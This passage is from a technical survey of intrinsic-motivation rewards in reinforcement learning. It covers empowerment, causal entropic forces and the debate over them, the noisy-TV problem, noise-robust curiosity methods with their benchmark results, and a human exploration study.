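After one press, the agent can choose between a lamp it knows and some other lamp, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. But before the first press, the panel and the television look equally worthless, and a greedy agent would prefer any third room that offered a little reliable control. An agent rewarded for information gain would go straight to the panel.

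Salge and colleagues described empowerment as a complement to curiosity because it identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work. They also speculated that a long enough horizon might make up for the agent's lack of curiosity. An agent that expected to understand its neighbour better after a few encounters could accept a loss of empowerment now for a gain later. Their greedy agent couldn't do this because its calculation didn't include learning.

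### Actions fixed in advance

The n-step formula assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts. Klyubin and colleagues described the agent as choosing "blindly", without looking at its sensor readings along the way. Engineers call this *open-loop* control. In *closed-loop* control, later actions can respond to what the agent has just seen.

The assumption can hide control completely. Suppose a coin toss sets a bit N to 0 or 1. The agent sees N, then sets a second bit, A, by pressing a button marked 0 or one marked 1. A lamp then shows A XOR N, so it is on if A and N differ and off if they match. Only the lamp counts as the final state.

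If the agent must choose a button before the toss, the lamp comes on half the time whichever button it chooses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can wait for the toss, it can press the button that differs from N to turn the lamp on, or the one that matches N to turn it off. Both plans always work, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The coin is equally random in both cases, but it removes all of the agent's control only when the agent must choose before the toss.

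One-step empowerment gives the right answer when calculated after the toss, because once N is known, each button has one certain effect on the lamp. Klyubin and colleagues allowed for this with *contextual* empowerment, which averages over the situations an agent can recognise before it starts. They showed that knowing the context never lowers empowerment. Contextual empowerment does not help with noise that arrives during a sequence, because the agent in the n-step formula still can't react to it.

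Salge and colleagues used fixed sequences because these are much easier to calculate. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they cited an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which it raised empowerment. The lamp example shows that an agent's control can depend entirely on feedback. How often that happens in practice depends on how much the agent can correct along the way. A walker on an icy path can still reach the door by checking their position after each slip, but may end up almost anywhere if they plan every step in advance.

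In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra replaced fixed sequences of actions with options. An option in their sense is a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the current state. The agent picks an option and follows it until it ends, and a second part of the system tries to infer from the final state which option it was. The more accurate the inference, the higher the reward. In the lamp example, "turn it on" and "turn it off" would be two options, and the lamp's final state would show exactly which one the agent had followed. The measure is still mutual information, but between the final state and the agent's choice of option instead of its choice of individual actions.

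### When too few samples make noise look like control

Calculating empowerment over fixed action sequences underestimates it. Estimating it from too little data has the opposite effect, and the overestimate is largest where there is most noise.

Suppose an agent tries each of the four buttons in the noise room once. The four pictures all differ with probability

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / 16⁴ = 2730/4096, or about 0.67

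If the agent takes these observations at face value, each button appears to produce a picture of its own, and the estimate is 2 bits. Even when some of the pictures match, the estimate is usually well above zero. The averages for all four rooms are:

| Room | True empowerment | Average estimate from one press per button |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 2 |
| Noise room | 0 | 1.85 |
| Harmless-noise room | 2 | 2 |
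| Slip room | 0.451 | 1.55 |

On average, the agent would rank the noise room above the slip room, even though its buttons do nothing in the noise room. The television is especially misleading because it has so many pictures that they rarely repeat. An agent using this estimate could end up in front of the television, as a curious agent could, but for a different reason.

More data reduces the error. The estimated mutual information in the noise room still averages about 0.08 bits with 100 presses of each button, and about 0.008 bits with 1,000. But an agent that looks several steps ahead has far more than four sequences to try. An agent that compares many states will also tend to pick those whose empowerment it has overestimated most.

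Continuous sensors make the problem worse, because exact readings almost never repeat. The simplest remedy is to sort readings into bins. Salge and colleagues warn that if the bins are too narrow, each action can appear to have its own outcome, so every state gets the maximum value, the logarithm of the number of actions. Bins that are too wide hide real differences. Bin edges can also create false differences in control. If an agent can move 0.2 units along a line and the bins round to whole numbers, it seems more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a small move from 1.5 can cross an edge.

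Another remedy is to assume that the noise has a simple shape. In 2011, Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone modelled the outcomes of each action as a normal distribution. The distributions for actions with slightly different outcomes then overlap, so the agent no longer treats every small difference as a sign of control. The method can handle complicated relationships between actions and outcomes, but it was too slow to run on a robot in real time.

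In the study of unpredictable neighbours, Salge and colleagues used a stronger simplification. They measured how four action settings and four sensor readings varied together across all 6,250 runs, and fitted a linear channel with normally distributed noise. If they had treated every exact final position as a separate outcome, their 625 sequences would have appeared to give log₂ 625 = 9.29 bits almost everywhere. The fit pools the runs, so a chance difference between two of them has little effect, but a linear model blurs sudden changes, such as when a box comes within reach.

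Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, calculated the capacity of such linear systems without dividing time into steps. Their formula separates variation caused by the control signal from variation caused by noise in the system and sensors. In their example, lengthening the horizon eventually stopped increasing empowerment, because only the recent part of the control signal still affected the final state. Researchers have since trained neural networks to represent more complicated systems so that the channel is again linear with normally distributed noise.

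A method that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise is to test the agent's control on fresh data. One set of trials trains a decoder, which gives a probability q(a|s') for each action that might have led to an outcome. A new set of trials then tests it, using the inequality

I(A;S') ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s')

In the noise room, a decoder that has memorised which picture followed which button seems to show 2 bits of control on the trials it has seen. On fresh trials, its average score can't exceed the true value, 0, and will be far lower if the decoder is confident in what it memorised. A decoder that gives every button a probability of 1/4 scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra used the same kind of bound when they inferred options from final states. The bound can still underestimate control. If the decoder is too weak to recognise the effects of the agent's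 actions, the control room will look like the noise room.

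## 2013: causal entropic forces, which count every future path

Empowerment counts only the variety that the agent's actions explain. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a measure that covers every path a system might follow from its present state, whatever makes the paths differ.

They started from entropic forces, which physicists already used. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random motion tends to crumple them. The force is F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the possible arrangements, and ∇ gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements that a system could have now with the paths it could take in future:

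S_c(X,τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

- X is the present state, meaning the positions and momenta of all the parts. Every path starts there, so x(0) = X.
- τ is the horizon, or how far ahead the measure looks.
- x(t) is one possible path from time 0 to time τ.
- Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of that path, averaged over everything the surroundings might do.
- ∫ … Dx(t) adds up the contributions of all the paths.
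- k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result to physical units.

Without the constant, and with logarithms in base 2, this is ordinary entropy in bits, applied to whole paths. The causal entropic force pushes the system towards states where it is higher:

F(X₀,τ) = T_c ∇_X S_c(X,τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X₀ is the system's current state. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force and can differ from the temperature of the surroundings.

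The causal entropic force is zero if the dynamics are the same everywhere, if the time horizon shrinks to zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. The force needs randomness because random pushes take the place of the moves an agent might make. This is an important difference from empowerment, which can be high in a deterministic world.

### Four simulated systems

In the simulations, the randomness came from a heat bath at a fixed temperature T_r. At short, regular intervals, the bath damped the momentum of the parts under the causal entropic force and gave them a random, normally distributed push. The rest of the motion was deterministic. The force on part j then becomes

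F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

where f_j(0) is the first random push on that part. The force is an average of these first pushes, weighted by the diversity of the paths they lead to. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that an agent could estimate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world.

The first system in "Causal Entropic Forces" was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force drove it to the centre, which the paper explains is the point farthest from the walls, where random motion can follow the greatest variety of paths. The second system was a cart with a hanging pole. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and balanced it. From the upright position, the cart needs less energy to swing the pole to any other angle.

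The third system was modelled on tool-use tests for chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal and a small disc for a tool. A second small disc stood for an object inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. Under the force, the large disc knocked the tool into the tube, which freed the object so that the large disc could push it around.

The fourth was based on a test in which two animals must pull on a rope together. Two discs in separate compartments could each push a handle on a shared string. Pushing both handles at once pulled much harder on a third disc, which was out of reach. They started in different positions, so the two discs with handles had to coordinate when they began pushing. Each was under its own causal entropic force, and they lined up, pushed together and brought the third disc within reach.

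In all four systems, interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart, the force had to supply more energy than it takes to lift the hanging pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. Wissner-Gross and Freer concluded that causal entropic forces might be the basis of a general, perhaps universal, physical model of adaptive behaviour.

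### A formula without actions

The path entropy formula contains states but no actions, so it can't tell which differences between paths an agent could have chosen. Its counterpart for a single step is

H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S'|A)

which adds control and noise together. In the four rooms, the agent's random button presses play the part of the random pushes:

| Room | Control | Noise | One-step path entropy |
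|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise room | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless-noise room | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slip room | 0.451 | 1.549 | 2 |

The noise room scores highest, although its buttons do nothing. The harmless-noise room scores 1 bit more than the control room because of a ceiling light that the agent can't influence. The slip room has an unreliable panel but ties with the control room. It would still score 2 bits if the panel slipped so often that the buttons had no effect.

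These scores equal the prediction errors of the untrained model from the section on curiosity. Both measure how uncertain the next state is to someone who doesn't know which button the agent pressed. But the prediction error in the control room disappears as the model learns, while path entropy stays the same however well the agent knows the room. Over ten presses, path entropy is 40 bits in the noise room and 20 bits in the control room.

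In a 2013 online discussion, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a researcher who worked with Daniel Polani called empowerment an "essentially identical concept" that had come first. The one-step scores for the two measures agree in the control room, which has no noise, and differ most in the noise room, where empowerment is 0.

A dial whose setting and noise both follow normal distributions shows how far the two measures can move apart. The reading is the setting plus the noise. The setting has a variance of 3, which is also the most the agent is allowed. If the noise has a variance of 1, the reading has a variance of 4. If the noise variance rises to 15, the reading's variance rises to 18, and its entropy grows by

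½ log₂(18/4) = 1.085 bits

Meanwhile the capacity of the channel from the setting to the reading falls from

½ log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit to ½ log₂(1 + 3/15) = 0.13 bits

The noise term grows by 1.95 bits and control shrinks by 0.87, so the total rises even though the agent has lost most of its control. Making the dial stronger can raise entropy by the same amount. With the noise variance still at 1 and a setting variance of 17, the reading's variance is again 18 and its entropy rises by 1.085 bits, but capacity rises to 2.085 bits. Someone who saw only the change in entropy couldn't tell whether the noise had increased or the dial had become stronger.

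Later work put actions back into the formula. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* describes a "kicked" version, which counts only the variety that follows from an initial action. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) uses the entropy of actions and states together.

### Uniform noise, and whether it produces any force

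None of the four simulations contained anything like a noisy television. The heat bath had the same temperature everywhere, so no region was noisier than another. It also pushed only the parts that the causal entropic force could move. If we treat the pushes as the agent's actions, no other randomness remains, and path entropy measures only the variety those actions produce. The cooperation puzzle is a partial exception because the random pushes on each disc act as noise for the other, though they were equally strong everywhere.

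A box with one hot half would be a better test. Larger random pushes in the hot half would make a particle's future paths more varied, whether or not it could steer. But it isn't clear that the original box should have produced any force. Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that the force is exactly zero when noise is the same everywhere and time moves in steps.

Kappen's argument starts from the fact that, when each state depends only on the one before, the entropy of a path is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps. If the noise in a step is normally distributed with variance ν, the step's entropy in bits is

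½ log₂(2πeν)

This total depends on the noise, not on where the system is heading. If ν is the same in every state, the total is the same from every starting point, so it doesn't rise in any direction. A full path records the effect of every push, and the pushes are equally varied whether the pole is upright or falling. Klyubin and colleagues avoided this problem in their cart and pole by looking only at the final angle, sorted into bins, so different sequences of pushes could have the same result.

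If ν varies from place to place, Kappen's formula gives a causal entropic force towards states with noisier futures, provided the system is fully observed and the walls get no special treatment. Each step in a region with four times the noise variance adds 1 bit more path entropy than a step outside it.

Kappen considered some ways a force could still arise, one of which involves the walls. Suppose a particle steps left or right with equal probability, which gives it 1 bit of entropy per step. Next to a wall that sends it back to the cell it came from, it still has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of entropy. If the calculation discards any path that hits the wall, only one outcome remains and the entropy is 0. This difference would produce an inward force, caused by the walls rather than the noise. Wissner-Gross and Freer give paths outside the allowed region a probability of zero, and they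 illustrate the idea with a force pointing away from an excluded region. But Kappen notes that they also describe the collisions as elastic, meaning the particle loses no energy when it bounces, and he argues that such bounces leave path entropy unchanged.

Another possible explanation is hidden variables, which Kappen says might account for the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the particle or the pole. Making the time steps ever shorter doesn't help either, because the path entropy then has no finite value. One can measure it relative to a reference motion instead, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify one. Kappen's proof means that the published formula alone doesn't explain the two simplest simulations, though it doesn't show that any of the simulation results were wrong.

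### The argument over intelligence

Wissner-Gross presented the work to the public in much broader terms. He told Inside Science that he viewed it as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", and he founded a company, Entropica, to apply it. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, attacked these claims in a *New Yorker* essay.

Marcus and Davis called the physics "make-believe", since no physical law makes a real cart balance a pole or draws a gas particle to the middle of its box. They also thought the examples were handpicked. An ape offered a grape and a cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting forever to keep both options open. People who marry give up options on purpose, which doesn't make them irrational. They argued that to fit such cases, the theory would need a different account of what counts as an option each time.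 They added that success on a few toy problems was no evidence that the method could compete with existing AI.

The objection about physics matters less if the force is a rule for designing agents, and Marcus and Davis accepted that it could in principle be useful as one. Their point about options is harder to answer. In the tool puzzle, freeing the object increased the variety of paths because the simulation's designers had made it a movable disc and counted its motion. The four rooms have a simpler version of the same problem, because path entropy counts all 16 television pictures as if they were options.

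The nearest thing to a reply was *Stuck in the middle again*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2013). Ball defended the work as exploratory physics, in which researchers often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule. He thought the published article was modest, but after watching Entropica's promotional video he agreed that the video's claims went too far. He also quoted Davis, who attributed part of the disagreement to their different fields. Davis thought physicists may value a simple equation that produces roughly intelligent behaviour, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories with more explanatory or computational power.

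Canessa (2013) argued in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he had published the main relations between force and entropy about a decade earlier, in a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body.

### Counting different views

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, replaced path entropy with a simple count. Their agents were discs on an endless plane, and each saw the others through a ring of 40 sensors that were either on or off. At every step, an agent could keep its speed, slow down, speed up, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It then followed a rule called future state maximisation:

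1. For each of the five moves, list the positions the agent could reach over the next few steps, usually four.
2. Work out what its sensors would show at each position.
3. End any branch that leads to a collision.
4. Choose the move that leads to the largest number of different views.

Groups of 50 agents formed tight flocks that moved in almost the same direction, and collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control case. Charlesworth and Turner hadn't programmed the agents to stay together or line up. The flock is orderly because the rule counts the views an agent could have later, and an agent inside such a flock has many ways to change its position relative to its neighbours.

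The simulation contained no noise, and each agent predicted that the others would keep going straight at a constant speed, so in its model all differences between the views it counted came from its own moves. This makes the count similar to empowerment, which Charlesworth and Turner thought had the most in common with their method. Both measures also become uninformative when the resolution is too fine. With too many sensors, every view is unique and the count no longer distinguishes between moves, just as bins that are too narrow give every state the maximum empowerment.

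If the agent's model included noise, the count would include random outcomes as reachable states. The four rooms would score 4, 16, 8 and 4, in the order of the table, so the noise room would again come first. A count also ignores probability. A television that nearly always showed the same picture would still score 16 if the other 15 were possible, although its entropy would be close to zero. In one variant, Charlesworth and Turner gave their agents a noisy model of their neighbours' movements, but they reported how well the flock lined up, not whether agents preferred less predictable neighbours.

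*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) replaced the count with an entropy based on how often each view occurs along the possible paths, and *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026) also uses these frequencies. The 2023 model still assumes that neighbours move in straight lines, so its measure too leaves out their unpredictability.

Even without a television, an agent that counts views can behave differently from one that maximises empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) found that agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into bands moving in opposite directions, whereas future state maximisation produces a single aligned flock. The choice of measure may not explain all of this difference, because the empowered agents also had continuous states and actions, while the flocking agents had on-off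 sensors and five fixed moves.

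## 2017 to 2026: the noisy TV, and curiosity rewards built to ignore it

When researchers brought curiosity to deep neural networks, many went back to rewarding prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) considered rewarding learning progress, but wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

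Pathak and colleagues gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent that tries to predict every pixel will stay curious about the leaves forever. They divided the causes of change in an agent's view into things it controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it can't control that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They wanted the agent to be curious about the first two and ignore the third.

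Their system learns which parts of the view to keep:

1. An encoder network turns each observation s into a shorter list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the features come to hold whatever helps with the guess.
3. A *forward model* takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
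4. The reward is the forward model's squared error, r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖², where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale.

With no other reward, this agent crossed a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In a 3D maze, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

The features remove noise that is separate from the agent's actions, but not noise that interferes with them. In the noise room, the television picture carries no information about which button the agent pressed, so the features can leave it out, and the 4 bits of permanent reward disappear. In the harmless-noise room, they can keep the agent's part of the outcome and drop the ceiling light. In the slip room, the lamp is the only clue to which button the agent pressed, so the features have to keep it, and the forward model still can't predict the slips. An agent that has learned all four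 rooms would therefore choose the slip room, where 1.549 bits of error remain, over the control room, where none do.

### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They compared four kinds of input to the forward model: raw pixels, the inverse-dynamics features just described, features from a network trained to compress images, and *random features* from a network that keeps its random starting weights. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%.

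The agents also tended to avoid dying, although Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death only sent an agent back to the start, which it had already learned to predict, so staying alive earned more reward.

Results this good suggest that noise is rarely a problem in these games. To show where the method fails, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that controlled it. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still found the maze's reward after a long run. Burda and colleagues concluded that an agent that creates randomness itself can keep rewarding itself without making progress. Later papers usually cite this experiment for the "noisy TV" problem, although Schmidhuber had earlier used the example of a screen of white noise. The problem also affected inverse-dynamics features, as *How to Stay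 Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out.

The remote control matters because it makes the picture evidence about the action. Suppose a television always shows one of 16 pictures, and pressing the remote replaces the picture with a random one. The inverse model infers a press from a change of picture, which it can detect only if different pictures have different features. If the features sorted the pictures into two equal groups, half of the presses would leave the features unchanged. The best features for inferring the action therefore distinguish all 16 pictures, which leaves the forward model with 4 bits of noise at every press. If the picture changed at every step whatever the agent did, the features could omit it.

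Hou and colleagues tested the effect of noise in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They removed the usual reward, divided the space of positions and speeds into 100 bins, and recorded how many each agent visited. The noisy version added a second control, which froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers whenever the agent set it above zero. The agent using inverse-dynamics curiosity visited 90.9% of the bins without the extra control and 12.8% with it. Part of that drop occurred because a frozen car can't reach new bins, but other methods lost far less under the same conditions.

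*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) proposes training the features differently, by pulling together those of neighbouring video frames. The paper gives an intuitive argument that random television pictures, which follow one another in every combination, would all end up with nearly the same features and become easy to predict.

### When noise becomes familiar

Another family of rewards doesn't predict what comes next. Count-based novelty rewards the agent for states it has rarely visited, usually with

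r = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The reward falls with every visit, whether or not the agent could have predicted the visit, so a finite set of random states eventually loses its appeal.

The count reward shrinks slowly, so an agent can waste a lot of time on noise. The four rooms have 32 possible states, and 16 of them are television pictures. An agent that always goes where the count reward is highest will even out its visits to the 32 states, so it will spend half its time in the noise room. After 3,200 presses, it has seen each state about 100 times and earns 0.1 per press. After 320,000, it earns 0.01. A task reward, if there is one, will eventually outweigh the count reward, but without one the agent will keep spending half its time in the noise room.

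Counting doesn't work when every observation is new, as in most video. *Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and three co-authors introduced in 2018, estimates familiarity without counting. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output, and its error is the reward. The error is small for observations like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

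RND's second network only has to match the first network's output for the picture already on the screen, whereas a forward model has to predict which picture will come next. Each picture always gets the same output, so with 16 pictures the second network has 16 outputs to learn, after which the reward is gone. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ different images, about 10⁶⁰, so the agent will never see the same one twice. The reward then shrinks only if the second network learns to match the first on images it has never seen.

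Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this in *Curiosity-Critic*, in an experiment described in full below. Half of a grid showed a new 200-pixel image at every visit. When RND received the agent's position on the grid as its input, the agent spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the other half, where there was something to learn. When RND received the images instead, the agent spent 1.3% of those steps there.

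In the maze experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television that it could watch at any time. RND gave its highest rewards for watching. A modified version of RND with a memory of past surprises did too, though the television distracted its agent less. Of the curiosity methods compared, only the modified version beat an agent with no curiosity reward, and the margin was small.

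RND can also lose time to noise with a limited range. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared an RND agent with a *goal-conditioned* one in a maze of four connected rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The agent's observation included an extra number, which was drawn at random between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was zero elsewhere. The goal-conditioned agent had a single target state and no bonus for novelty. It heads for states that its network represents as similar to the goal, and the similarity falls for places it has visited without success.

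The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. It also visited 91% of all states, compared with 36% for the goal-conditioned agent. The random number had raised the number of states from 121 to 371, and all the additional states were in the noisy room, so staying there makes sense for an agent that values every state equally. Noise lowered both agents' success rates modestly, by about 11% from 90% for the RND agent and by about 8% from 98% for the goal-conditioned agent.

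Those figures compare two different algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of noise on RND. A second experiment helps, in which Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random number with an extra dimension that the agent could move along freely but that was irrelevant to the goal. The RND agent again covered more of the states, 65% against 40%. Its reward favours unfamiliar states whether the agent reaches them through its own actions or by chance.

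### Subtracting the noise

If the trouble with prediction error is the part that never goes away, an agent can estimate that part and subtract it. Augustine Mavor-Parker, Kimberly Young, Caswell Barry and Lewis Griffin built this into the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, the method in the 2021 paper on staying curious. They took inspiration from acetylcholine, a brain chemical that neuroscientists associate with uncertainty. A network predicts both the next state and how far the true outcome is likely to stray from that prediction. As Hou and colleagues summarise it, the reward is

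r = ‖s' − f(s,a)‖² − λ Σ(s,a)

where f is the predicted state, Σ is the predicted variance, and λ sets how much of it to subtract.

With λ = 1, the reward is zero for both a fair coin that produces 0 or 1 and one that produces 0 or 100, because the squared error of the best prediction equals the variance. With λ = 0.9, the reward is 0.025 for the first coin and 250 for the second.

The subtraction only works if Σ measures chance alone. On the lamp panel with unknown wiring, an agent that gives each of the four lamps a probability of 1/4 expects a squared error of

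(3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75

If the agent reports all of this uncertainty as variance, it subtracts 0.75 from 0.75 and has no reason to try the buttons. If it reports too little variance for the television, it will keep watching. The agent has to distinguish its own ignorance from chance before exploring, when it has the least data.

*Curiosity in Hindsight*, by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues (2023), instead uses information available only after the step. The model receives a summary of the unpredictable part of the outcome, and must reconstruct the whole outcome from that summary, the state and the action. In the harmless-noise room, the summary would record whether the ceiling light came on. The model still has to learn which button lights which lamp, so the agent earns a reward until the model has learned the wiring, and nothing after that. In the noise room, the summary is the picture itself,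 which leaves nothing to reconstruct. The difficulty is keeping the summary free of anything the agent could have learned to predict. If the summary recorded the lamp as well as the ceiling light, the error would disappear in every room, and so would the curiosity reward.

### Measuring progress with deep networks

By 2025, Hou and colleagues had returned to the reward that Pathak and colleagues thought impractical, in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. A second, the *error model*, estimates what the prediction error would have been for the same observation and action before the latest round of training. The reward is that estimate minus the first network's current error. Both are measured as the logarithm of the mean squared error, so halving the error earns the same reward whether it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. On static,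 the error stops falling, so the average reward is zero.

The current error comes from an observation the network hasn't trained on yet, so memorising old television pictures doesn't count as progress. The error model also gives an average, which fluctuates less than a single past error. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They also call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their bound shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain, so a larger reward doesn't always mean the agent learned more.

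They first measured the rewards on images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it was higher for the random digits. A third method, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving a higher reward for the random digits throughout training.

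The second test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, repeated with 10 random seeds. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places on average. They visited 1,340 when the noise was instead a random photograph that replaced the agent's view whenever it chose to stand still. Both averages were the highest of any method. Without noise, the episodic method was slightly ahead, with 1,276 places to about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring.

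The Mountain Car results show the same trade-off more clearly. The ensemble method trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. The two episodic bonuses reward observations that are far from others in the episode.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
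| Episodic bonus (temporal distance) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Episodic bonus (learned metric) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least to noise, but it ranked fifth of seven methods without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points across only five runs. In Atari games where standing still produced random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The learned-metric bonus, which had been the best method in *Space Invaders*, lost its entire score.

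Bhaskara and Wang compare the main model's current error with the error that will remain when learning is over. A critic network learns to predict, for each state and action, how wrong the model still is just after training on it. The reward is the model's error before training minus the critic's prediction. The critic can become accurate long before the model does, because learning how hard a place is to predict is easier than learning what happens there. The critic resembles the confidence module that Schmidhuber added in 1991, but his reward was the fall in that module's estimate, rather than the current error minus the estimate.

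Their test world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The model had to predict the pattern from the agent's position. In the noisy half, its best guess was 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an average error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. They measured success by the model's average error on the left half alone, over five runs.

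| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Known noise level subtracted | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| RND on positions | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
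| RND on images | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

The prediction-error agent, which uses Schmidhuber's first reward of 1991, moved into the noisy half and stayed. Its model ended up no better on the learnable half than an untrained one. The agent rewarded for improvement did far better, but was still worse on average than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang left out the confidence module from Schmidhuber's second design, so this isn't quite a test of that design. Their version compares the error on a single picture before and after training on it, the comparison Oudeyer and colleagues had objected to in 2007.

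Random movement did well partly because the learnable half was right beside the other half, with nothing in the way. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement would be a much weaker baseline in a maze.

The count-based agent's high error is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to time wasted on noisy cells, but the agent spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random agent did, and its error was still more than twice as high. The version of Curiosity-Critic with a separate estimate for each cell spent little time in the learnable half but had a low error. The order of visits may matter as well as their number, since the model trained on one cell at a time and could have lost what it had learned about others. The experiment shows clearly that an agent can ruin its model by seeking noise, but it is less clear why the better methods rank as they do. Bhaskara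 and Wang have yet to test Curiosity-Critic outside this small grid.

### People in a noisy environment

Researchers have often assumed that people don't have the noisy-TV problem, since hardly anyone watches static. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using an environment of 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen. Participants moved between states by choosing one of three discs under the image. Six states formed a path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and 50 made up a random region.

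One disc in the fourth state of the path led to a random one of these 50 images. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and either of the other two led to another random image. The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. But the path almost always led to the same goal, which was worth 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others. Those who had found the 4-franc goal knew that no other goal was worth more.

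The analysis covered 57 people. In the second half of their first search, they spent more time in the random region than in the first half, and less in the traps. After finding a goal, people in the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region. That was reasonable, because two better goals existed and they couldn't know that neither was in that region. But their searches didn't get shorter over the next four rounds, and some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the region. Not knowing the route probably doesn't explain this, because when the participants drew a map at the end, at least 75% of them correctly drew each link from the traps to the last state before the goals.

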